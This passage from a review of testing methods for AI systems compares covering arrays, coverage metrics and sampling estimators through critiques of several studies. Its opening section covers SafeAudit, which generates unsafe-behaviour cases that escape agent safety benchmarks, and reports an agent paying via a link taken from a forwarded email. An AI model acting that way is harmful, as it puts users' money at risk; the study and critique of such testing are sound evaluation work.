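4. The *uncovered rate* is the number of cases still unsafe after the last rule, divided by the number generated.

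In the billing head example, a benchmark rule might require the agent to ask the user whenever a search returns several people. If the agent then asks, the benchmark covers the case.

Chen and colleagues tested four environments from each of three safety benchmarks. They compared SafeAudit with DirectGen, which asks a model for failures in a single step, and SIRAJ, an earlier method that starts from a fixed list of risk categories. Each method had a budget of 500 cases per environment. The table averages the uncovered rate, in per cent, over the four environments and three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B):

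| Benchmark | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (everyday tasks) | 17 | 28 | 46 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| ToolSafety (misuse of outside tools) | 18 | 28 | 35 |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and model, and SIRAJ had it in the other five. In one new case, an agent had to answer an invoice email and use the payment link in it. The agent answered the right email but took the link from another, forwarded email. The researchers conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. In their results, the rate exceeds 20% in 19 of the 36 combinations, but in none of the 12 from AgentHarm.

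### What the uncovered rate measures

The uncovered rate depends heavily on the agent, although it is meant to describe the benchmark. In the email environment of Agent-SafetyBench, it was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 27.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.8% for GPT-5. An agent that follows rules well makes the benchmark look more complete. So does an agent that would have acted safely without any rules, because those cases stay in the denominator. An incompetent agent may have the same effect if it cannot carry out the unsafe action. That might explain the low figure for Llama, which completed 56% to 72% of harmless tasks without the rules, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini.

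The main comparison used small models that were already old, but Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger ones on five environments. GPT-5's rates were between 6.6% and 13.4%, well below the headline figure of 20%, while Qwen3-32B's were between 27.8% and 46.4%. A team with a better model than GPT-5 can't infer much from the headline figure.

SafeAudit also had an advantage over DirectGen because its first prompt included an instruction to "maximize rule resistance" and discard patterns that simple rules would block. DirectGen's prompt had no such instruction, and rule resistance is what the researchers then measured. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from that instruction rather than from listing workflows.

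The text of the paper describes adding the rules to the agent's prompt step by step, but the printed algorithm returns to the original prompt each time and adds a single rule. Under that procedure, a case counts as uncovered if no rule stops it alone, even if two rules together would. This would make the benchmark look less complete than it is. Repeated runs would make it look more complete. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 90% of runs on some case, whatever the rules. With 12 rules the case gets 12 runs, and one safe result is enough to count it as covered, so it stays uncovered with a probability of 0.9¹², or about 28%. Trying the rules in random orders changed the uncovered rate by a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points. If the agent gets one rule at a time, the order shouldn't matter, and that variation is noise from the agent and the judge.

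The judge is a fine-tuned model with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-4.1, SafeAudit still beat DirectGen in all four environments, but its lead fell from 25 points to 12 in the email environment and from 31 to 14 in the home-control environment. People could also disagree about what should count as unsafe. For example, if a user has told the agent to choose a contact without asking, some people would blame the user for the result.

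Chen and colleagues don't claim absolute completeness, because they consider the space of unsafe interactions unbounded. They instead offer a coverage curve, in which the uncovered rate rises as they test more cases and then levels off. This is an odd measure of coverage, because the rate is a fraction, and a larger sample from the same source should make a fraction more precise, not higher. A rising curve means that later cases in the pool were unsafe more often than earlier ones. The researchers would need to count distinct patterns to show that testing had reached more of the space.

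The study is still good evidence that an agent can be safe on every case in a benchmark and unsafe on others that use the same tools. It is much weaker evidence of how much a benchmark misses, because nobody knows how many unsafe patterns exist.

### Covering outputs instead of inputs

Another response is to classify the system's outputs. The calendar assistant can receive endless different messages, but a tester might reasonably describe its behaviour with three factors, each with three levels. The assistant calls `create_event`, some other tool or no tool. Its reply confirms, asks a question or declines. Afterwards the calendar holds the right event, a wrong one or none. Together these factors give 27 combinations.

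In *Reverse N-Wise Output-Oriented Testing for AI/ML and Quantum Computing Systems*, Rihani (2026) builds covering arrays from such classes. In an *output covering array*, every achievable combination of classes for any *s* output factors appears in at least one row. Each row describes a result, so the tester has to find an input that produces it. Rihani searches for that input with a program that runs the system on candidate inputs, counts how many output classes differ from those in the row, and changes the best candidates until one matches.

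The paper does give measurements, but none of them involve a language model. Rihani used a standard classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. He divided its output by prediction, confidence, calibration, and fairness by sex and by age, then planted eight faults:

| Method | Tests | Output pairs covered | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output covering array | 189 | 96.8% | 8 |
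| Random inputs | 189 | 89.2% | 6 |
| Pairwise array over inputs | 25 | 62.3% | 3 |
| Random inputs | 25 | 58.1% | 2 |

The paper emphasises the gap between eight faults and three, but the method that found eight used more than seven times as many tests. With equal numbers of tests, the output array found eight faults and random inputs found six, a small difference in a single experiment with planted faults. The array's 189 tests are also puzzling, because the five output factors have only 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations, and covering only pairs should take far fewer tests. Some of the classes are doubtful as well. Calibration compares many predictions with many outcomes, as Rihani points out, so it is unclear how one test could be "overconfident".

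Finding the inputs would be harder for an AI system. Rihani reports 100 to 200 model calls for each target combination. At 150 calls each, 189 targets need 28,350 calls, which took under two minutes for the census classifier. An assistant would need about eight hours at one call per second, and most conversations take longer than a second. The search also needs small changes that bring an input closer to the target, and text has no reliable measure of closeness. Even after the search finds a suitable message, the assistant may respond to it differently on the next run.

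If the search fails, the tester doesn't know whether the combination is impossible or the search was too weak. The most interesting combinations are the ones that should be impossible, such as the assistant confirming a meeting but leaving the calendar empty. That would be a serious failure, and a thousand messages that don't trigger it are only mild reassurance that no message will. The classes of output are useful even without a search. A team can sort its existing test results into the 27 combinations and see, for example, whether the assistant has ever declined a request.

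### The systematic testers' reply

Systematic testers reply that even an incomplete list lets them see what the tests left out, such as the 72 triples that the nine-test table misses. If a model writes 500 requests and the assistant passes them all, nobody can tell from the total whether any request was in Japanese with 50 tools available. To find out, someone would have to label each request by language and number of tools, which means writing part of an input model.

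Chen and colleagues did much the same to check whether their cases were new. A language model labelled each case with one of five ways in which the fault enters, such as ambiguity or outdated information, and one of four stages at which it occurs, such as retrieving data or checking the result. It also added a short free-text description. The first two labels form a table of 20 cells, which in combinatorial testing terms is two factors with five and four levels. The researchers used the table only to judge novelty, but it could also show which cells have no tests, and the generator could then be directed to fill them. They name the lack of such feedback as a limitation of SafeAudit. Combining the two approaches in this way looks better than using either alone, because the model supplies variety and the table shows the gaps. However, the table still cannot reveal a factor that nobody has listed,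 such as apostrophes in names.

For the order of tool calls, the reply is that testers don't need all 111,110 sequences. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, failure reports that involved sequences generally depended on whether one event had happened before another, even if other events came between them. If tool calls behave similarly, testers only need to cover every order of a few calls. The 14 tests that cover all ordered triples of ten events assume that each event happens exactly once per test, but an assistant may search the calendar three times and never book a room. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes a variation that lets tests repeat or omit events. With repeats allowed, ten tools have 10³ = 1,000 ordered triples. A run of five calls contains at most ten of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 runs.

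Longer runs are more efficient. A run that goes through all ten tools in the same order three times contains every ordered triple in 30 calls, because a triple's first call can come from the first round, its second from the second and its third from the third. A tester can send that sequence straight to the tools, but no user message will reliably make a model produce it, and an early failure may invalidate the rest of the run. The run also covers only the order of calls, with one choice of arguments and one history of results.

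Samplers have a partial answer to the charge that a sample can't show what it missed. AgentAssay borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the tests produce *d* distinct sequences of tool calls, of which *f*₁ appear exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose 30 runs of the calendar assistant produce 12 sequences, with six seen once and three seen twice. The estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so the tests have covered about two-thirds of the sequences. If the next run produces a new sequence, the estimate rises to about 21 and coverage falls to 61%, which is reasonable because finding a new sequence this late suggests that more remain. The formula estimates how many sequences are missing but doesn't identify them. It also applies only to the kind of requests in the sample, so if all 30 were in English,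 the estimate leaves out any sequence that only a Spanish request would trigger.

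## Do failures depend on a few nameable factors?

Advocates and critics of covering arrays disagree most about what causes failures. The method is useful if failures depend on a few factors that a tester can name beforehand. In conventional software, reported failures rarely depended on more than four factors, though researchers counted the factors only after someone had found each failure. A language model's failures might depend on more factors, or on ones a tester couldn't name beforehand. Several experiments that varied more than one part of a prompt at a time provide relevant evidence, though most were designed to answer other questions.

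### What each side predicts

Suppose a team runs the calendar assistant on all 81 rows of its input model. Advocates expect most failures to have a short description, such as "Spanish with a missing detail". Every row that fits the description should fail on most of its prompts, whatever the conversation length or number of tools. Critics expect prompts within the same row to give different results, because the failure depends on a phrase or topic that nobody listed. If whole rows fail, critics expect an irregular pattern that takes most of the factors to describe.

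Each factor may also make failure a little more likely without any particular combination triggering it. Say the assistant fails in 2% of runs with English and one tool, 6% with Spanish and one tool, and 10% with English and 50 tools. If the effects add up, it should fail in 2 + 4 + 8 = 14% of runs with Spanish and 50 tools. If it fails in 50% of them, the two factors *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The *order* of an interaction is the number of factors involved, here two.

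A small covering array is most useful when failures depend on two or three factors interacting. If the factors' effects only add up, a tester can find them by changing one factor at a time, and covering pairs reveals little more. A pairwise array will miss most failures that need five or six factors to interact.

### Words as factors

*Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn, Kampel and Leithner, 2023) was the first attempt to apply covering arrays to language models. It treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as levels. In "Arrange a short meeting with Ana", for example, "arrange", "short" and "meeting" might have three levels each. That makes 27 possible sentences, and nine of them are enough to cover every pair of word choices.

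The researchers applied this to yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and tested two models of the time, T5 and LLaMA. They assumed that replacing words with synonyms preserves a question's meaning, so the original answer could serve as the oracle. This assumption can fail. For example, "date" can mean "appointment", but replacing "appointment" with "date" in "arrange a short appointment with Ana" changes the request.

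Accuracy on the new sentences was roughly the same as on the originals, according to a summary in *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (Perko, Nica and Wotawa, 2024). This suggests that pairs of synonyms did little harm overall, though accuracy would also stay the same if rewording turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

The same team later presented a tool that measures such changes directly (Leithner, Kampel and Garn, 2025). It checks how consistently a model responds when synonyms replace parts of a prompt, with consistency defined as the share of reworded questions that get the same answer as the original. The example dataset, *KomMKonLLM*, has 27 questions and pairwise arrays with up to three synonyms per word. The team ran it on six models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-r1.

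That is a better measure for this purpose, but it doesn't show whether one word or a pair of words changed the answer. To find out, a tester would have to restore the original words one at a time in each sentence that changed the answer. The project page, SBA Research's *KomMKonLLM*, claims coverage only of the "modelled input space", such as one sentence and its variations.

### One medical question in 24 versions

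Perko and colleagues varied whole phrases instead of single words. They described a woman with fluid discharge from the breast and a firm, painless lump, and asked GPT-4o for diagnoses. The prompt had four factors: how it introduced the symptoms (four levels), what kind of diagnosis it asked for (six), whether it mentioned the patient's age and gender (two), and any constraint on the answer's style or length (four). These allow 192 prompts, but they needed only 24 to cover every pair of levels from different factors. They took three diagnoses from a medical website's symptom checker and scored each answer by how many of them it included.

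They emphasise that only one of the 24 prompts produced all three diagnoses. Grouping their scores by the kind of diagnosis requested gives a more orderly picture:

| Diagnosis requested | Scores out of 3 in the four tests |
|---|---|
| not specified | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| a probable diagnosis | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| a differential diagnosis | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| an emergency diagnosis | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| the three most likely | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
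| the ten most likely | 2, 2, 3, 2 |

Each group of four tests includes all four introductions and all four constraints. For half of the levels, the score stayed the same whatever else changed. A single factor therefore explains much of the variation. This is partly because an answer with ten diagnoses has more chances to include the right three, which the researchers didn't adjust for.

The prompt that scored 3 is harder to explain. It asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, introduced the symptoms as a high-level overview, mentioned age and gender, and set no constraint. No single level explains the score, because each also appears in tests that scored lower. Four of its six pairs of levels appear in no other test, so the cause could be any of those pairs, a larger combination, or chance.

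An interaction between factors may also affect answer length. Six prompts asked for fewer than 100 words, and one of the answers exceeded the limit. Its prompt was the only one of the six that also asked for ten diagnoses, which are plausibly hard to fit within that limit. But the same prompt contains other pairs that appear in no other test, so the array isn't enough to confirm that this pair caused the failure.

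These results come from one patient and one scored answer per prompt, so repeating a single run could change the conclusions. The experiment still shows that a tester can learn more from a covering array by grouping its results by factor than by counting how many tests passed.

### The order of multiple-choice answers

Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, ran a larger experiment with sequence covering arrays. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and picked two subjects at random from each of its four categories. Each question has four options, which can appear in 24 orders. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo each question in its original order and in six others that together include every order of any three options. They counted the model as inconsistent on a question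 if any of the six answers differed from the original answer, whether or not the original was correct.

| Subject | Correct in original order | Changed in at least one of six orders | Changed in at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 72% | 50% | 25% |
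| Business ethics | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| College computer science | 54% | 79% | 51% |
| Algebra | 21% | 98% | 85% |

The less accurate the model is on a subject, the larger the share of questions with a changed answer. Whether the order affects the answer seems to depend largely on whether the model knows the answer. In algebra, the model's accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random would give the same answer in all seven orders on only one question in 4,096, so the 98% is weak evidence about the effect of order. A tester can easily name difficulty as a factor, but usually can't set it without first running the model.

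To check how much the six orders missed, the researchers also ran all 23 reorderings of each question in four subjects. The six orders flagged 78% as many questions as the full set in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra. The provider's daily limits prevented them from completing the other four subjects.

The comparison lacks a baseline of six random orders, so these percentages don't show that the array works better than random selection. If a question's answer changes in 6 of the 23 reorderings, six different orders picked at random would include at least one of those 6 about 88% of the time. If the answer changes in only one reordering, they would include it 26% of the time. In three of the four subjects, most of the flagged questions changed in at least three of the array's six orders, so many of these inconsistencies were probably easy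 to find, and random orders might have done just as well.

The choice of factor is also open to question. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models favoured certain answer letters or positions. If position is what matters, the natural factor is the correct option's position, which has four levels. The array covers every order of three options but not every position. Its six orders and the original never put the option first labelled A in third place. If the model tends to overlook the third option, these runs cannot reveal it on questions whose correct answer is A. The four orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put every option in every position, with three fewer runs per question.

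The experiment therefore can't show whether the failures depended on one factor, such as position, or on the relative order of three options. The researchers leave the search for the responsible combinations to future work. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same order, so some of the changes were random. The researchers suggest covering each combination more than once, which would help separate random changes from those caused by the order. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an old model in 2025, and a current model that knows most of these answers might change far fewer of them.

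### Crossing every setting with every other

A full crossing gives better evidence about interactions than a covering array because it includes every combination. Research on prompt formats has produced several measures of sensitivity, but these don't necessarily detect interactions. According to *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026), Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used the spread between the best and worst accuracy. A later measure by Zhuo and colleagues (2024) is close to an average difference between pairs of settings. If accuracy is 80% with the best format and 60% with the worst, neither measure shows whether one feature or several together caused the difference.

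Guerra-Solano and Li measured how stable a model's answers are when it plays a persona, such as a biologist or an old person. They tested every combination of four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures, 48 settings in all. Testing 41 personas in each setting took 1,968 evaluations per model. Each evaluation covered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, so each of the five small open models gave nearly ten million answers.

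How the question was asked affected stability more than the persona's wording or the temperature did. Varying all three usually produced more instability than varying one. Additive effects alone would produce the same pattern, so this isn't evidence of an interaction. The researchers don't fit a model that separates additive effects from interactions, but part of their published data allows a simple check.

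Their four ways of asking are really two factors with two levels each. The prompt asks either for the answer alone or for an explanation too, and it either does or doesn't tell the model to consider its persona. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for each combination, averaged over everything else. The last column shows how far the fourth combination is from what the first three predict if the effects add up:

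| Model | Answer only | Answer only, persona | Explanation | Explanation, persona | Difference from sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.5 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 66.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 38.4 | 35.1 | 35.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.6 | 50.4 | 61.7 | 55.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 32.3 | 32.0 | 32.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.4 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.7 | −1.1 |

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the persona instruction lowered the error rate by 7.2 points and the request for an explanation raised it by 4.1. If the two effects simply added, the error rate with both would be 57.6 − 7.2 + 4.1 = 54.5%, and the actual figure was 55.4%. The effects were nearly additive for four of the five models, but in three of those four the persona instruction had almost no effect.

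The smallest Llama model is the exception, and unreadable replies probably explain at least part of it. The researchers' program counted a reply as wrong if it couldn't find an answer there. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the persona instruction raised the share of unreadable replies from 1.0% to 17.4%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the share rose only from 6.9% to 10.6%. This is a clear two-factor interaction, and a pairwise array would include the bad combination. The same instruction made Qwen2.5 1.5B's replies easier for the program to read, so a tester can't assume that a bad combination for one model is bad for another.

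The averages could hide more complicated interactions. Each figure in the table combines 41 personas, four persona wordings and three temperatures, and an effect that appears in only some of those may cancel out. The averages also combine thousands of questions. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy differed by an average of just 1.6 points between two randomly chosen settings. Yet of the questions it answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 47% correctly in all 48.

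Some of that inconsistency is bound to be chance. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time, whatever the setting, has only a 9% chance of being right in all 48 independent runs. The rest could come from interactions between the settings and particular questions. Average effects can therefore be additive without explaining individual failures, which are what a team using covering arrays usually wants to find.

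### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) is the most direct study of how many factors interact. It examines *perturbations*, which are changes to an input that shouldn't change the right answer, such as blurring a photo or adding a typo. Each perturbation has five levels of severity, plus a level for no change. The researchers measured a model's accuracy with one or two perturbations at a time and used the results to predict its accuracy with three or four.

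Three perturbations with six levels each allow 216 combinations. One has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. The researchers ran the 91 with at most two perturbations, trained a predictor on the results, and compared its predictions with measurements of all 216. They did this for four image models and one language model. They report an aggregate error of less than 7%, and over 90% of the individual predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, although that figure includes the 91 combinations used for training. The errors were largest where all three perturbations were severe, averaging about 11 points for one of the models.

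This supports the view that interactions of order three or more are usually modest. It doesn't show that effects simply add up, because the predictor had data on every pair. Arif and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether perturbations act independently, but they don't report its results for the five models. If the effects are independent, they expect the accuracies under each perturbation to multiply. For example, if accuracy is 90% with one perturbation, 80% with a second and 70% with a third, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% with all three.

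Multiplying the accuracies under each perturbation is right only for a model that makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs. The language model was 91.2% accurate before any perturbation. Two harmless perturbations would each leave it at 91.2%, but the rule would predict 83.2% for the pair and wrongly suggest an interaction. Dividing the product by the original accuracy corrects this. The corrected rule still assumes that the perturbations affect inputs independently of each other. If typos and synonyms both confuse the model on the same difficult questions, accuracy with both will be higher than the rule predicts.

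The predictor may also make higher-order interactions look more important than they are. It is a *random forest*, which averages the outcomes of similar training examples, so it can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training data. This is true even if three severe perturbations simply add up to more damage than any two. Some of the error in the worst region may therefore come from this limit rather than from interactions. Adding some combinations of three perturbations to the training data improved the predictions for four, which could mean that real third-order effects exist or that the training data had lacked examples with low enough accuracy.

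The language task was very different from a conversation with an assistant. A model called RoBERTa had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The perturbations were synonyms, typos, contractions and changes in punctuation, and the severity was the number of edits. At the highest severity, three perturbations make 15 edits to a sentence, which may well change its meaning. Predictions were fairly accurate for this task, but the researchers suggest that some combinations may have had little effect, which would make their results easy to predict.

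The result is also an average. A tester who knows that accuracy falls to 70% under three perturbations still doesn't know which 30% of questions fail, or whether one perturbation alone would have caused each failure. The study is somewhat encouraging for a team that wants to estimate its overall failure rate, but it is weaker support for the claim that pairwise tests will find most failures.

### An experiment that could settle it

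None of these experiments classifies failures by the smallest combination of factors that reproduces them, which is what the dispute is about. A better experiment would test every combination of factors on a current model and keep the result of every run. Eight factors with two levels each would be enough, since the 256 rows would allow interactions of any order up to eight. Ten prompts per row and ten runs per prompt would require 25,600 conversations, which is a lot for a product team but far fewer than the ten million answers per model in the persona study.

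The analysis could proceed as follows:

1. Before writing any prompts, fix the list of factors and the highest failure rate to tolerate.
2. Mark each row whose failure rate exceeds the limit.
3. Set aside the rows in which some prompts nearly always fail and others nearly never do. Something outside the list is responsible for these.
4. For each remaining failing row, find the smallest set of its levels such that every row containing that set also fails.
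5. Count the distinct sets of each size.

The calendar assistant's 81 rows show why step 5 should count sets, not rows. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a Spanish request is missing a detail, and also when a contradictory Japanese request comes after 50 turns with 50 tools. The first set of values appears in nine rows and the second in one, so two-factor failures make up 90% of the failing rows but only half of the sets. The nine-test array would catch the first failure with test 5 and miss the second.

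The limit in step 1 can make effects that only add up look like an interaction. In the earlier example, the failure rates were 6% for Spanish, 10% for 50 tools and 14% for both. If the team sets the limit at 12%, only the combination fails, and the analysis attributes the failure to a pair of factors. The researchers should repeat the classification with several limits and compare each combination's failure rate with the sum of the separate effects.

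If most of the distinct sets contain two or three levels, the advocates are right about the order of failures. Many sets of five or more levels, or many rows set aside in step 3, would support the critics. If the sets change completely whenever the limit moves, the failures probably have no particular trigger, and the team would learn more by estimating failure rates than by covering combinations.

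A full crossing still can't show whether the list of factors was good. To find out, the researchers would need to collect failures that someone else found, such as those reported in user complaints, and check how many the listed levels reproduce.

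## Does higher coverage mean more failures found?

Every systematic method produces a coverage figure, such as the share of pairs tested, neurons activated or tool sequences reached. A team that stops testing once this figure is high enough assumes that higher coverage finds more failures. But higher coverage may only make the tests more varied, without exposing new failures.

Adding tests raises both coverage and the number of failures found, so comparing test sets of different sizes can give a misleading answer. Suppose the calendar team picks rows at random from its 81, with repeats allowed. Nine rows cover about 65% of the 54 pairs on average, and 18 rows cover about 88%. The 18 rows will usually find more failures, even if failures are unrelated to pairs.

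A fair comparison therefore has to hold the number of tests fixed, and even then the result depends on what kinds of failure the system has. The covering array and the base-choice design both have nine tests, but the array covers all 54 pairs and base-choice covers 30. If the assistant always fails on one pair, and each pair is equally likely to be the bad one, the array is certain to include it and base-choice has a 56% chance of including it. If the assistant always fails on a single level, such as Japanese, both designs include it and the array's extra coverage doesn't help.

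### Neuron coverage and errors

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, attracted critics soon after Pei and colleagues proposed it in 2017. In 2019, Li and colleagues argued that coverage doesn't correlate with a network's error on natural inputs. As summarized in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022), Li and colleagues also argued that sorting activations into a few classes creates a space in which natural inputs are sparse and adversarial ones abundant. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues asked in the title of a 2020 paper whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure. Most of this debate concerned image classifiers.

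Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, carried the question over to language models. They chose BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama and T5, which range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. Four of the tasks were classification: sorting news, judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation. The researchers compared seven measures, several of which use the range of values that a neuron takes on the training data:

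| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold |
| Multisection coverage | slices of each neuron's training range that some test reaches |
| Boundary coverage | neurons that some test pushes above or below their training range |
| Strong activation coverage | neurons that some test pushes above their training range |
| NLC | how much the neurons in a layer vary, alone and together |
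| NLC+ | the same, ignoring inputs that would lower the figure |
| Causality-aware coverage | causal links between neurons in neighbouring layers that the tests reveal |

They used three thresholds for the first measure and three numbers of slices for the second. That makes 11 variants, or 33 configurations across the three models in the main tables.

The first experiment applied small edits to 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. One batch of 5,000 edited inputs contained only *errors*, where the edit changed the model's answer. A control batch of the same size contained only *noise*, where the answer stayed the same. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" has no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flips the answer. If a coverage measure responds to errors, adding the error batch should raise coverage more than adding the noise batch.

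The table shows how much each batch added, in percentage points, for models that write text one token at a time, as chat assistants do:

| Measure | Added by noise | Added by errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage (100 slices) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

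One batch of errors raised Llama's boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%, but the harmless edits in the noise batch produced nearly the same increase. Without this control, the result would have looked impressive. Ren and colleagues point out that several earlier studies relied on before-and-after comparisons without such a control.

The average extra coverage from errors is given as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in a passage in the results, while averaging the differences in the paper's table gives about 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are tiny, though the difference is probably not just chance, since it was statistically significant for most measures when the researchers repeated the comparison on five subsamples. With a difference this small, a tester who sees coverage rise can conclude very little about whether the new inputs contain errors.

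Another problem with NLC is that adding tests can lower it. It measures how widely activations are spread, so new inputs that resemble the old ones reduce the average spread. Adding errors lowered it in every case. NLC+ avoids some of these drops by skipping such inputs, but its result then depends on the order of the inputs.

### Neuron coverage and variety

The same measures did much better at detecting variety. The researchers took a small subset of the original inputs and added slightly edited copies until it matched the original set in size. A good measure of variety should score this padded set lower than the original. They also made a larger padded set from the same subset, which they expected to score in between. The measures produced the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Llama's boundary coverage, for example,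 was 45.0% for the original inputs and 26.3% for the padded set of the same size.

In a second test, the researchers varied the balance of categories by comparing 2,500 inputs from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For BERT, neuron coverage at the highest threshold rose from 59.0% to 67.5% when they doubled the inputs within one category, and to 83.0% when the extra inputs came from a second category.

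Most of the exceptions came from NLC and NLC+, or from thresholds so low that coverage was already close to 100%. This result is useful to a team that has thousands of unlabelled inputs but can label only a few hundred, one of the uses Ren and colleagues suggest. It doesn't show that the more varied set contains more failures, because the models had classified the original inputs in these experiments correctly.

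### Neuron coverage as a guide for fuzzing

A measure that barely distinguishes errors from noise could still help a fuzzer, because small advantages may add up over thousands of mutations. To test this, the researchers started from 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 more by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions of the fuzzer also kept mutants that raised coverage and mutated them again:

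| Guidance | Inputs that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56% and the introduction as 3.35%. The results support the abstract, because 20.45% minus 15.89% is 4.56 percentage points and no comparison in the table gives 3.35. The paper calls the gain slight, which seems too modest, because it amounts to 29% more failures from the same number of inputs.

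Plain neuron coverage gained only 0.15 points, and chance alone would often produce differences of half a point if the 10,000 inputs were independent. The other gains are too large to dismiss as chance, but coverage may not have caused them. The unguided fuzzer, as the paper describes it, mutates only the initial inputs, while the guided ones also mutate their own mutants. Their texts can therefore accumulate several edits, and a second edit may be more likely to cause a failure when the first has already made the text slightly odd. The combined fuzzer keeps mutants that raise any of three measures, so it keeps more of them, which could explain why it did best. Several edits may also change a text's meaning, in which case a different answer is no longer a mistake.

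A better control would keep the same number of mutants as the guided fuzzer, but choose them at random, and mutate those again. If the guided fuzzer still found more failures, the difference would be due to the coverage measure.

For translation and summarisation, the researchers measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% without guidance and by 10.65% with all three measures, a similar pattern. The guided run took about 7,700 seconds, compared with 265 for classification. The paper does not report how long unguided mutation took, so it is unclear how many more failures an unguided fuzzer could have found in the time spent computing coverage.

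### Combinations of neurons

A natural extension is to treat the neurons themselves as factors. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues did this in DeepCT, which they published in 2019. Each neuron has two levels, active and inactive, and the tester counts how many *t*-way combinations within a layer appear in at least one test. Two neurons have four combinations: both active, both inactive, or only one of the two. A layer with *n* neurons therefore has

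C(*n*, *t*) × 2ᵗ

combinations to cover, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* neurons. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, this is about 2 million when *t* is 2 and 1.3 billion when *t* is 3.

Size alone needn't rule the idea out. If a tester could switch 1,000 neurons on and off at will, 14 tests would cover every pair, by the same formula that gives ten tests for 126 on-off factors. But a tester can choose only the input, which determines the state of all the neurons at once. Some combinations may be impossible for any input, and the tester has no list of them. So 80% coverage could mean that the tests missed a fifth of the possible behaviour, or that they covered everything possible.

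Ren and colleagues left DeepCT out of their experiments because the computation it requires grows exponentially with *t*. They list the DeepCT study among those that tested a coverage measure by adding adversarial inputs to ordinary ones. Their own noise batch showed that coverage in such a test may rise mostly because the added inputs are new. DeepCT is an interesting link between covering arrays and neural networks, but evidence that it helps find failures in language models is missing.

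### Combinations in training and test data

Coverage of input combinations doesn't require access to neurons. Any collection of data can be described by a few factors, even if nobody designed it as a covering array. Cody and colleagues define the *t*-way coverage of a collection *D* as

|*D*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|

where *D*ₜ is the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in *D*, and *U*ₜ is the set of all valid ones. They also use a measure that compares two collections:

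|*T*ₜ \ *S*ₜ| / |*T*ₜ|

This is the share of the combinations in *T* that don't appear in *S*. For example, if the calendar assistant's logs contain 50 pairs and the team's tests lack 15 of them, the figure is 30%. It measures how much of real use the tests leave out, without assuming that every possible pair matters.

The researchers tried it on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images, tested it on rotated ones, and described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its *region*. To get the region, they trained a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, then divided a map of the results into 25 squares. They called an image familiar if all six of its pairs appeared in the upright images, and unfamiliar otherwise. All figures are percentages:

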